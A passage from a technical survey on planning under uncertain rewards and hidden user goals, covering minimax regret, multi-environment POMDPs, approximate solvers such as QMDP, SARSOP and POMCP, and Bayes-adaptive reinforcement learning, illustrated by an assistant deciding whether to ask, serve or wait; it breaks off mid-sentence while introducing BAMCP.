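Maximin planning remains a linear program. For a fixed policy, finding the worst reward function means minimising a linear function under linear constraints, and linear programming duality lets the planner include that calculation in its own program. If the only constraints are separate bounds on each reward, the agent can set every reward to its lower bound and solve one ordinary MDP. This is the worst case because the weights on the rewards are never negative. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit McMahan, Gordon and Blum with an efficient linear-programming method for maximin.

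Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that minimax regret over a polytope is NP-hard. Under this criterion, the worst case depends on both the policy and the policy it is compared with. Suppose option X is worth between 2 and 10, and option Y between 3 and 4. Maximin chooses Y, because its lowest possible value is 3 and X's is 2. The largest regret from choosing X is 2, which occurs when X is worth 2 and Y is worth 4. The largest regret from choosing Y is 7, which occurs when X is worth 10 and Y is worth 3. Choosing X with probability 7/9 and Y otherwise minimizes the worst-case expected regret, at about 1.6.

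The largest regret always occurs at a corner of the polytope. If the planner could list the corners, it could use the program for a finite list, but thirty separate intervals produce more than a billion corners.

Regan and Boutilier therefore add reward functions as they need them. Their algorithm solves the linear program for a short list of reward functions, finds the reward function under which the resulting policy has the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no reward function gives the policy more regret than the linear program computed. In their tests this took few rounds, but each search for the worst reward function required solving an integer program with a binary variable for every state-action pair.

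### Nondominated policies

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set. The competitor that causes the most regret must be nondominated, since otherwise the adversary could switch to a better competitor under the same rewards. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this fact to replace the integer program with a small linear program for each nondominated policy, which finds the rewards that give that policy the greatest advantage over the current one. On small random problems, this took roughly a tenth of the time that the integer program took.

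The planner first has to find the nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts with one and tries changing its action in a single state. It then uses a linear program to find rewards under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If such rewards exist, the algorithm solves the MDP for them and adds the optimal policy to its list. The list is complete when no single change to any listed policy yields an improvement.

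The length of the list depends mainly on how many independent numbers define the reward function. For random problems with 64 states, the averages were:

| Numbers defining the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) speeds up the search for nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal throughout some region of the reward space, and the regions tile the space. The algorithm calculates the boundaries of one region, then solves the MDP for a reward function just across each boundary. It doesn't have to compare each new policy with all the earlier ones, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. But that number can be as high as |A|^|S|, which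 is more than 10⁴⁴ for 64 states and 5 actions.

Both pairs of researchers found that part of the list is usually enough. In Regan and Boutilier's problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, after which each regret calculation took less than half a second. In Oh and Kim's problems with 64 states and four reward numbers, 842 of the about 10,700 nondominated policies were enough to bring the error below 1%, and an approximate version of their algorithm found these in 33 seconds. A system could find such policies before it interacts with the user. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier also add or remove policies as the user answers questions.

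### When the dynamics are uncertain too

The linear programs require every candidate to have the same transitions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that when transitions can differ between candidates, optimizing minimax regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of candidates. This result covers deterministic policies that respond only to the current state.

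The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into an MDP. The agent passes through one state per variable and chooses 0 or 1 in each. In each clause's MDP, the first choice that makes the clause true leads to a reward of 1. A single policy has zero regret in all the MDPs exactly when its choices satisfy the whole formula. Only the transitions differ between the MDPs, so this hardness result does not apply when only the rewards are uncertain.

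Planners for uncertain transitions often assume that the uncertainty about each action is independent, which lets them consider the worst case one step at a time. This is too pessimistic when the goal is fixed. Suppose a user wants the same drink, either A or B, on two days, and the assistant serves A and then B. Ignoring discounting, it earns 10 on one day and loses 10 on the other, for a total of 0. An adversary that could change the goal overnight would make both drinks wrong, for a total of −20. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) reduces this pessimism by letting the adversary change the environment only every n steps. A larger n is more accurate but takes more computation.

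Independence doesn't make regret easy to calculate either. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking a bound on one policy's worst-case regret is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. Their results also concern problems where the transitions are uncertain and the rewards are known.

### Several environments and a policy that can learn

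An assistant that watches its user faces uncertain dynamics even if it knows how the physical world works, because people with different goals behave differently. Each goal defines a separate environment, so the problem is a multi-environment MDP, or a multi-environment POMDP if part of the state is also hidden.

Planning for the worst goal in a hidden-goal MDP is as hard as planning for the average one. The proof that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete also shows that the worst-case problem is at least that hard, because an assistant can average the maximum reward only by earning it for every goal. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is no harder, by proving that the worst-case problem over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment POMDPs in general.

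Brice and colleagues' result applies to uncertain rewards, because one can translate different reward functions into different dynamics or starting states in partially observed problems. They also prove that with n environments, the agent never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. Their practical algorithm solved problems with up to 574 states, but none with a horizon longer than seven steps.

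By the minimax theorem, the best worst-case return equals the Bayes-optimal return under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the Bayes-optimal return lowest. A cautious planner therefore doesn't need to be given a prior, but it still has to find the least favourable one and solve the resulting Bayesian planning problem.

Bovy and colleagues use this connection to classify worst-case problems over a limited number of steps.

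| What the agent observes | One known environment | Worst of several | What differs between environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | P | PSPACE-complete | Transitions, or only the labels that identify states |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete | Any part of the model |
| Partial information, with no randomness after the start | NP-complete | NP-complete | Any part of the model |
| The true state, with the same probability everywhere | NP-complete | In NP | That probability |
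| The true state, with a probability that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Those probabilities |
| Partial information in general | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Any part of the model |

If the agent sees the full state and the environments differ only in their rewards, the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in, and the linear program above still solves the problem.

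Two of the classes stay in NP because choosing at random among problems in either class gives another problem in that class. If the agent observes nothing in each of several environments, it still observes nothing when one of them is chosen at random. The optimal policy therefore mixes a few fixed sequences of actions, which are short enough to guess and check. But a random choice among fully observed MDPs is not fully observed, because the agent can't see which MDP was chosen. The class of deterministic problems includes the problem of an assistant whose questions have fixed answers for each goal, so its problem stays in NP when it plans for the worst goal.

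Restricting an agent to simpler policies doesn't necessarily make planning easier. If the agent may use only its latest observation and the time, planning for one POMDP is NP-complete. Bovy and colleagues show that planning for several environments is complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE. The agent can't remember its earlier random choices, so it can't coordinate later ones with them.

### Seeing the state and learning the goal

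Occasional disclosure of the true state helps when it is equally likely everywhere. More frequent disclosure never hurts, so the planner only has to prepare for the environment with the lowest probability of disclosure.

When the probability of disclosure varies between states, the agent may have to reach a state where disclosure is likely without knowing which states those are. In Bovy and colleagues' proof, each environment corresponds to a clause of a formula. Each time a variable is given a value, a new coin is flipped and the agent has to name the side that is up. The agent will probably see the coin if that value satisfied its environment's clause, and probably won't otherwise. Even after seeing the coin, it can't be sure which environment it is in. To succeed in every environment, it needs a strategy that satisfies every clause. The rewards and transitions are the same in every environment,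 and only the observation probabilities are uncertain.

A fixed goal is different, because the uncertainty ends once the user states the goal in full. If the user has a 10% chance of doing so at each step, the chance that the assistant still doesn't know the goal after 44 steps is below 1%. Partial evidence can also permanently rule out some goals. Suilen points out that in a multi-environment MDP, an environment the agent has ruled out stays ruled out, so with six possible goals the agent can rule one out at most five times. This limit doesn't apply to evidence that only makes a goal less likely.

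### What caution gives up

If the A-or-B assistant can ask again, its best maximin policy is to ask and then serve, which guarantees 8.5 for either goal. So caution alone doesn't stop an agent from asking. The fast linear program produces the compromise instead of asking because, like planning with the mean reward function, it leaves out what the assistant could do with the answer.

Maximin can discourage questions even when the planner accounts for the answers. Suppose the earlier user, who gets −19 from B and −20 from anything else, also loses one point when asked a question. Asking first lowers the worst return from −19 to −19.05, so a maximin planner serves B immediately. A minimax regret planner asks first, because asking leaves this user only 0.05 short of their best possible return and the others 1.5 short.

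Ignoring probabilities can also lower the average reward. If A has probability 0.95, serving it earns 9 on average, but without the option to ask, maximin still compromises and earns 3. An agent can instead randomize between serving A and compromising. Each extra 10% chance of serving A raises the average by 0.6 and lowers the worst case by 1.3. For uncertain rewards with known transitions, Xu and Mannor showed in earlier work how to use linear programming to find every efficient trade-off between performance on a nominal model and worst-case performance.

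A little adaptation can help much more than a better cautious policy. Lutz and colleagues studied systems that learn the true environment just before they start but can choose only from policies prepared in advance. In all their benchmarks, preparing a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than adding any later one, and in two of the six kinds of problem it eliminated the regret. In the A-or-B problem, preparing "serve A" and "serve B" would reduce worst-case regret from 7 to 0. Engelen and colleagues report a similar pattern for a machine with an unknown amount of slip, where preparing three settings instead of one cut the regret from 1/4 to 1/16. Both calculations assume that the system ends up using the best prepared policy, and neither includes the effort of finding out which one that is.

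Minimax regret can help a planner choose what to ask the user, because it indicates which missing information about the reward matters. Regan and Boutilier use it to choose questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" Each answer narrows the set of possible rewards, and the planner then recalculates. Minimax regret is a practical compromise when a designer has bounds on the reward but no prior over it, and can question the user before the agent acts. It is less suitable when the agent must decide during the task whether a question is worth the delay, because that decision again requires planning over what the agent might learn.

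The guarantees also cover only the reward functions in the set. If the set leaves out what the user wants, a plan can have low worst-case regret and still serve the user badly. Adding candidates makes that omission less likely, but it can only lower the maximin return or leave it unchanged.

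## Approximate solvers for partially observed problems

Exact planning with a hidden goal is usually too slow, so most planners approximate. QMDP assumes that the goal will become known after the next step. Point-based methods compute plans for a sample of beliefs, and Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action by simulation.

### QMDP

QMDP needs the current belief and a solution to the ordinary MDP for each goal. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with θ known. QMDP scores each action by the average

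Q(b, s, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ)

and takes the action with the highest score. With K goals, it solves K ordinary MDPs in advance and then needs only K multiplications per action at each step.

The scores would be exact if the user were certain to announce the goal right after the agent's next action. Information usually arrives later than that, so the highest score is an upper limit on what any policy can earn. In the A-or-B problem, the scores are:

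| Action | If the user wants A | If the user wants B | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Serve B | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Waiting scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 because QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal next turn and serve the right thing. But waiting leaves the belief at 0.6, so the scores stay the same and the assistant waits forever, earning 0. Both planners that use a single reward function do better. The one that uses the mean earns 3, and the one that uses the most probable estimate earns 2.

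QMDP also requires too much certainty before it serves A. It does so only when the probability of A is above 0.975, while the Bayes-optimal policy does so above 0.925. If each turn of waiting lost 2 points, QMDP would ask, but only because asking would then lose fewer points than waiting.

### Why it works with people

Suppose again that the user announces the goal with probability p each turn. When p is above about 0.30, waiting is the best policy, so QMDP, which waits, is optimal. At p = 0.1, QMDP earns about 6.6, compared with 8.5 for asking. QMDP therefore does well if users reveal their goals reasonably soon without being asked.

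When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, each movement towards a cup is evidence that they want that cup. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) uses QMDP for this task, with the person's inputs as the observations. The system "never tries to gather information", but it can plan quickly enough to react to the person, even when positions and movements are continuous.

QMDP can also help before the goal is clear. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and gave no help until they were confident of it. The follow-up paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), points out that some actions are useful for several goals. If two cups stand close together, for example, the arm can start moving towards both. According to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), the method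 made people significantly more efficient at grasping objects and, in later work, at a feeding task.

QMDP's assumption holds in some assistance games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's one-round method is a two-player version of QMDP, and it is exact in the games they identify because the human's first action reveals the goal. Outside that class, they consider planning over beliefs still too slow to do while a robot is running, even with the modified Bellman update.

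### Tests with users and deeper search

Fern and colleagues tested short-sighted assistants with 12 computer science graduate students in two games. In the doorman game, the player crosses a 49-square grid to fetch food, wood or gold and must open a door to leave each square. The assistant can open one door before each move. In the kitchen game, the player cooks one of eight recipes, and the assistant can do everything except pour ingredients or put them back.

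One assistant used QMDP with a fixed default user model. Another used rollouts, simulating the user finishing the task alone after one action by the assistant. In the doorman game, the fixed-model assistant saved players 51% of their actions on average, and the rollout assistant, which also updated its user model, saved 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

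In the kitchen, where both assistants used the default user model, the savings were 54% without rollouts and 64% with them. The assistant without rollouts tended to do nothing until its belief strongly favoured one recipe, a milder form of the endless waiting in the A-or-B problem. Rollouts probably reduced this waiting because they assume no later help, which makes delaying help less attractive.

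The researchers then added look-ahead, in which the planner simulated several steps of actions and belief updates and applied the rollout heuristic only at the end. They tested this on simulated users so that students would not have to take part.

| Look-ahead | Doorman: actions saved | Time per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.03 s | 63.8% | 0.01 s |
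| 2 steps, 2 samples | 59.7% | 0.35 s | 64.6% | 0.19 s |
| 3 steps, 2 samples | 62.3% | 2.61 s | 64.5% | 1.0 s |

The deepest search took about 80 times as long as no search. It saved eight more percentage points in the doorman game and made no significant difference in the kitchen. The gain in the doorman game may be overstated, because the simulated users followed exactly the user model the planner searched with.

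A third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files among 226 folders. Simulated users needed 1.23 clicks on average with the rollout assistant, 1.37 with an existing folder predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default. The rollout assistant revised its suggestions after every click and considered folders the user had never opened, and each change helped.

None of the tests let the assistant ask a question. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle questions. In the A-or-B problem, the planner needs three steps. If it applies QMDP's scores after one step of look-ahead, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9.0. With two steps, waiting is worth 8.6, and with three it is worth 8.1, which is less than the 8.5 for asking. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner would have to look eleven steps ahead before it asked.

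### Value vectors and point-based planning

Point-based methods account for what an agent will learn. They represent the value of a fixed plan as a weighted average of its values in each hidden state. "Serve A" earns 10 if the user wants A and −10 if not, so a planner can store it as the value vector (10, −10). "Serve B" is (−10, 10), "compromise" is (3, 3), and "ask, then serve what the user names" is (8.5, 8.5). For any belief, the planner averages each vector's entries, weighted by the probability of each state, and picks the plan with the highest average. The compromise never has the highest average, so the planner can delete it. The other three vectors give the optimal action for all of the infinitely many possible beliefs.

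In larger problems, the number of vectors becomes unmanageable. To look one step further ahead, an exact planner must consider every action combined with every way of assigning an old vector to each possible observation. With five actions and three observations, five vectors become 625 after one step and more than a billion after two, before the planner deletes any useless ones. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, judged exact planning infeasible beyond a few dozen states, although a robot can update a belief over a million states in real time.

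Point-based value iteration keeps at most one vector for each belief on a chosen list. For each of these beliefs and each action, it computes the beliefs that the possible observations would lead to and finds the stored vector that is best at each. It combines these vectors into a new one for the action, then keeps only the best action's vector for that belief. Each round takes polynomial time because the number of vectors can't exceed the number of beliefs.

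The result depends on which beliefs are on the list. Suppose the A-or-B planner lists only the belief 0.6. In the first round it stores the compromise, which is the best immediate action there. In the second round it evaluates asking, but the only plan it has for afterwards is the compromise, so it calculates the value of asking as −1 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.85. It never identifies asking as the better action. If the list also includes the beliefs 0 and 1, the planner stores "serve B" and "serve A" as well in the first round, and in the second it calculates the value of asking as 8.5.

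Pineau and colleagues bound the error that comes from leaving beliefs out. Let δ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one on the list, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Compared with an exact plan over the same number of steps, the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) × δ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a vector's error can extend over a whole stream of future rewards, and the other because errors build up from round to round. In the A-or-B problem, the bound is 20δ/0.0025, or 8,000δ. With eleven evenly spaced beliefs, δ is 0.1 and the bound is 800 points, though no policy in this problem can earn more than 10. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 8,000 beliefs.

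Three beliefs are enough in practice because an assistant that starts at 0.6 can only reach 0, 0.6 and 1. The bound still holds if δ is measured over reachable beliefs only, and δ is 0 with these three on the list. Point-based value iteration therefore searches for new beliefs one step away from those on its list and, as *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) describes, adds the one furthest from the list.

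### What makes a problem easy to approximate

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for these planners. In the Tag benchmark, a robot chases an unseen target around a grid of 29 cells. Tag has 870 states and was among the largest POMDPs anyone had attempted when it first appeared. Two years later, a point-based planner found a good policy for it in under a minute.

Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, explain this with the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain every reachable belief. They prove that a planner can estimate the optimal value from the starting belief to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the covering number for a suitable δ. Their algorithm searches the tree of future beliefs. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses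 that value instead of searching further.

Tag has a much smaller covering number than its 870 states suggest because the robot always knows its own position. Applied to a hidden-goal MDP, the same argument gives a covering number of at most

|S| × (K/δ)^K

for K goals. With 1,000 visible states, two goals and δ = 0.1, this is 400,000. Doubling the number of visible states only doubles it, but raising the number of goals to twenty takes it to about 10⁴⁹. The true number can be far smaller if users reveal their goals quickly.

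*Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports experiments on small benchmarks in which the covering number measured difficulty far better than the number of states did. But the covering number is hard to use for predicting difficulty, because researchers can compute it explicitly only in certain cases, as *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) notes.

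An optimal policy usually visits only a small part of the reachable set. Hsu and colleagues show that planning would be easy given a list of beliefs covering that part. Without the list, finding a good approximation is NP-hard, even when a short list exists. Planners therefore have to estimate which beliefs matter and revise the estimate as they run.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The lower bound comes from the vectors found so far, and the upper bound can start from a solution that assumes the state is visible. SARSOP explores the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the starting belief. It discards the beliefs that follow from an action once that action's upper bound drops below another action's lower bound. In the A-or-B problem, it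 would explore waiting first, because waiting has an upper bound of 9.5, and discard it once that bound fell below 8.5.

On a 2008 desktop computer, SARSOP found a good policy for Tag in 6 seconds, while the main competing solver had not matched that policy after two hours. SARSOP also took 72 seconds to solve a 2,653-state problem in which an underwater vehicle can determine its position only along two edges of the map. The vehicle has to detour to an edge before it can pass safely through some rocks, but a planner that assumes the vehicle's position is always visible often sends it straight across.

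When SARSOP stops, the remaining gap between its upper and lower bounds shows how far from optimal the policy could be. The policy may still be poor at beliefs the planner never sampled. The plan also depends on the user model, so a system that keeps revising its model has to solve the problem again each time. For this reason, Fern and colleagues considered point-based solvers too slow for their assistants.

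### Tree search and root sampling

An online planner plans only for the current belief and replans after each observation. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, builds a tree of possible histories by running many simulations.

1. Draw one θ from the current belief and keep it fixed throughout.
2. Move down the tree, preferring actions that have earned high returns or that few simulations have tried.
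3. After each action, sample what a user with this θ would do, and follow the matching branch.
4. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
5. Update the average return of every action taken along the way.

The first step is called root sampling. The simulations never apply Bayes' rule, but their counts give the right probabilities. In 1,000 simulations of the tea-or-coffee example, about 600 draw a tea drinker and 400 draw a coffee drinker. About 480 of the tea drinkers (80%) and 120 of the coffee drinkers (30%) walk left, so tea drinkers make up 80% of the simulations on that branch, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

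The tree branches on what the assistant could observe, not on θ, so simulations of both kinds of user share one set of averages until the users act differently. If the planner instead chose the best actions for each θ separately and averaged the results, it would be using QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation because it solves each case as if θ were already known.

With a correct belief and user model, the averages converge on the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but this can be slow. In the A-or-B problem, asking and then acting at random until the task ends earns about −0.4 on average, so early simulations make asking look worse than the compromise. The planner has to keep simulating the question until it learns to serve what the user names. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) describes POMCP as able to handle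 very large problems but "extremely poor" in the worst case, because the search is sometimes too greedy. A later planner, DESPOT, has a much better worst-case guarantee because it draws a fixed number of possible futures in advance and searches only those. It has been used to drive a vehicle through a crowd in real time.

Sampling can miss unlikely goals. If the true goal has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 simulations will draw it. This matters more if the agent also stores its belief as a set of samples, because θ never changes, so a goal that drops out of the set can't return unless the agent adds new candidates.

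### Methods for a hidden parameter that never changes

A fixed goal is one example of what Chen and colleagues call a POMDP-lite, a problem whose hidden variables stay constant or change in a predictable way. Their planner averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the ordinary MDPs for the different values of θ and adds a bonus to each action for the information it is likely to reveal:

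bonus = β × (expected change in the belief)

where β is a constant and the change is the same distance that appears in the point-based bound. At each step the planner solves a single MDP with the belief held fixed, acts, and then updates the belief.

In the A-or-B problem, asking has a 60% chance of moving the belief by 0.8 and a 40% chance of moving it by 1.2, for an average of 0.96. With β = 0, the planner optimises the mean reward function and compromises. With β above about 1.2, it asks. After the answer, the bonus disappears and the planner serves the right thing, earning the full 8.5.

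Chen and colleagues gave each online planner one second per step on two kinds of problem. In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid of rocks that may be valuable or worthless, and can examine them from a distance before deciding which to collect. In Battleship, the player fires at hidden ships. The table shows average returns, and a dash means the problem was too large for the planner.

| Planner | RockSample, 12,544 states | RockSample, 247,808 states | RockSample, 10⁸ states | Battleship, 10²⁰ states |
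|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 17.6 | 16.1 | – | – |
| SARSOP | 21.5 | 21.6 | – | – |
| POMCP | 20.0 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 119.3 |
| DESPOT | 20.8 | 21.1 | 12.6 | 117.4 |
| Average MDP, no bonus | 15.1 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 122.6 |
| Average MDP with bonus | 21.0 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 127.1 |

The planner without a bonus did worst in RockSample, where examining a rock takes a separate action that earns no reward. In Battleship it beat both tree-search planners. Every shot reveals something about the layout, so a planner collects plenty of information even if it never seeks any. A robot that watches a person work also collects information this way.

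The bonus is a crude substitute for the value of information, since it rewards any change in the belief, even one that would not affect what the agent does. The planner is guaranteed to be close to Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps, provided the bonus for each action only shrinks over time. But the proof requires β to be on the order of |S|²|A|/(1 − γ)², which is 200,000 with ten states, five actions and γ = 0.95. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues used much smaller values, tuned beforehand.

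### When observations are informative

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), make no assumptions about how the hidden state changes, but require every observation to be informative. If two beliefs p and q lead to predictions Kp and Kq about the next observation, their condition is

‖Kp − Kq‖ ≥ c ‖p − q‖

for some constant c above 0. In the tea-or-coffee example c is 0.5, because certainty about tea and certainty about coffee are a distance of 2 apart, and their predictions (80% left against 30%) are a distance of 1 apart. Under this condition, agents that start with different beliefs soon come to agree, so a planner can work from a short recent history.

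The resulting algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is much faster than exponential time but still far from practical. For n = 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Golowich and colleagues also proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can be substantially faster, even when the allowed error is as large as 0.1.

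The A-or-B problem fails the condition because waiting reveals nothing. It does meet the weaker condition in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), which requires only that some rule can guess the hidden state from the latest observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. With ρ = 1/2, the chance of at least one correct guess in ten steps is 99.9%. The planner can't tell which guesses were correct, so it tracks the probability that each was the most recent correct one. A linear program finds the best ρ for a given problem, whereas finding the best c is NP-hard.

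Any hidden-goal MDP with K goals has a ρ of at least 1/K, because the assistant sees everything except the goal and can guess that at random. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the rewards it earns. Under that assumption, a quasi-polynomial algorithm exists for any fixed number of goals, even if users' behaviour reveals nothing about their goals. But the exponent is proportional to 1/ρ, so with many goals the result helps only if users' behaviour identifies what they want. If each action revealed the goal half the time, ρ would be 1/2 regardless of the number of goals.

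Both theorems allow the hidden state to change at every step, so neither takes advantage of a fixed goal. Evidence about a fixed goal accumulates even when each observation is weak. If the tea drinker's walks to the cupboard are independent of one another, about eight are typically enough to raise the robot's belief in tea from 0.6 to 0.99.

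## Bayesian reinforcement learning when rewards must be learned

The planners in the last section started with a list of candidate goals and a model of the evidence for each. Often nobody can supply such a list, so the agent has to learn what its actions are worth by trying them, as in reinforcement learning. A Bayesian agent keeps a belief about every unknown payoff and uses those beliefs to plan. This is the hidden-goal problem again, except that θ now contains a separate unknown payoff for each action in each state.

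### Knowledge as part of the state

Michael Duff's thesis of 2002 gave the standard formulation, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. As Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it joins the physical state to the agent's current knowledge and treats the pair as a single state, or hyper-state. Most work on the model assumes that the rewards are known and the transitions are not, but it covers unknown rewards equally well. If only the rewards are unknown, the Bellman equation is

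V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) P(r | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ]

The first sum runs over θ and the second over next states s′ and payoffs r. P(r | s, a, b) is the probability the agent assigns to payoff r under its current belief b, and b′ is its belief after seeing r.

The first term is the mean reward from earlier sections. Learning enters only through b′. A planner that replaces b′ with the old belief b solves an ordinary MDP with the mean reward function. *EUBRL* (2025) calls this the mean MDP and describes it as a simple yet effective substitute for full Bayesian planning. The agent still updates its belief after each real step, but it doesn't account for future learning when it plans.

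Suppose one action is known to pay 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A second action pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It has two trials and ignores discounting. The mean planner takes the known action twice and expects 1.10. If the agent tries the unknown action first, it expects 0.5 from that trial. After a success, its estimate for the action rises to 2/3, so it repeats it. After a failure, the estimate falls to 1/3, so it switches to the known action. The total is

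0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

The unknown action is the better first choice even though its expected payoff is lower and the agent has only one trial left in which to use what it learns. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem balances immediate payoff against information exactly, without a separate exploration bonus.

### How fast the records multiply

With a uniform prior and payoffs of 0 or 1, the agent doesn't need to remember the order of events. It can keep two counters for each action, one for successes and one for failures, and estimate the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). If there is a single state and K actions, n trials can fill the 2K counters in

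C(n + 2K − 1, 2K − 1)

different ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Actions | Trials | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 286 |
| 2 | 100 | 176,851 |
| 10 | 10 | about 20 million |
| 10 | 100 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Keeping counts requires far fewer records than storing full histories, which already number more than a million for two actions and ten trials. For a fixed number of actions K, the number of records grows only polynomially with the number of trials n, but the exponent is 2K − 1. A problem with ten states and five actions in each has fifty unknown payoffs and needs a hundred counters.

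Unknown transitions add to this growth. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable hyper-states after t steps, which is ten billion for ten states and ten steps. Over a limited number of steps, the enlarged problem is still an ordinary MDP with finitely many states, but *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that it has exponentially more states than the original. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, consider exact planning intractable even for tiny state spaces. The records can grow without limit, and if the prior is richer than independent counters, the planner must also average over the whole belief to predict a single step.

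### When each action can be valued alone

In one important case, the agent can avoid this growth altogether. Suppose there is a single state, the actions have independent unknown payoffs, and the agent maximises discounted reward forever. This is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. John Gittins proved in 1979 that an optimal agent can give each action a number that depends only on that action's own record, and always take the action with the highest number. The Gittins index is

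G = max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹ ]

where t is the time at which the agent stops playing the action, and the maximum is over all rules for deciding when to stop. The index is the best average payoff, per discounted trial, that the agent could get from this action alone if it were free to give up at any time.

For an untried action with a uniform prior and γ = 0.95, stopping at the first failure gives a numerator of 2.27 and a denominator of 3.15, for a ratio of 0.72. A rule that continues after a failure if there have been enough successes does better, and the best such rule gives an index of about 0.76. The agent should therefore prefer the new action to one known to succeed 75% of the time, although it expects only a 50% chance of success on the first trial. With γ = 0.99 the index is about 0.87, because the agent has longer to benefit from a good discovery.

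A single action can produce only 5,151 different records in its first 100 trials. Ten actions with the same prior can share one table of that size, whereas a planner that treated them jointly would have to handle the 5 × 10²¹ records above. Computing the index is complicated, but the amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of actions.

The theorem requires the agent's record of each action to stay unchanged until the agent takes that action again. This condition fails when two actions share a parameter, because trying one changes the agent's belief about the other. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that shows each customer several products at once. Two selections with a product in common have related payoffs, so a sale from one is evidence about the other. The A-or-B problem is a more extreme case. Asking always has a payoff of −1, so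 its index, computed from its own payoffs, is −1, while the compromise has an index of 3. An agent following an index rule would never ask, because the whole benefit of asking appears in the payoffs of other actions.

The theorem also fails when actions change the state. A robot that walks to one workshop to test a machine must walk back before it can test machines in another. The value of a trial then depends on where it leaves the robot and what else is within reach, so it can't be calculated from the machine alone. A household assistant usually faces both difficulties, since a single preference affects the value of many actions and each action changes what the assistant can do next.

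### Tree search over what the agent might learn

Outside the bandit case, planners approximate. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, adapted the POMCP tree search to the Bayes-adaptive MDP and called the result BAMCP. Like POMCP, it uses root sampling, so each simulation follows one model drawn from the current belief. At each point in the tree, the simulation takes the action with the highest value of

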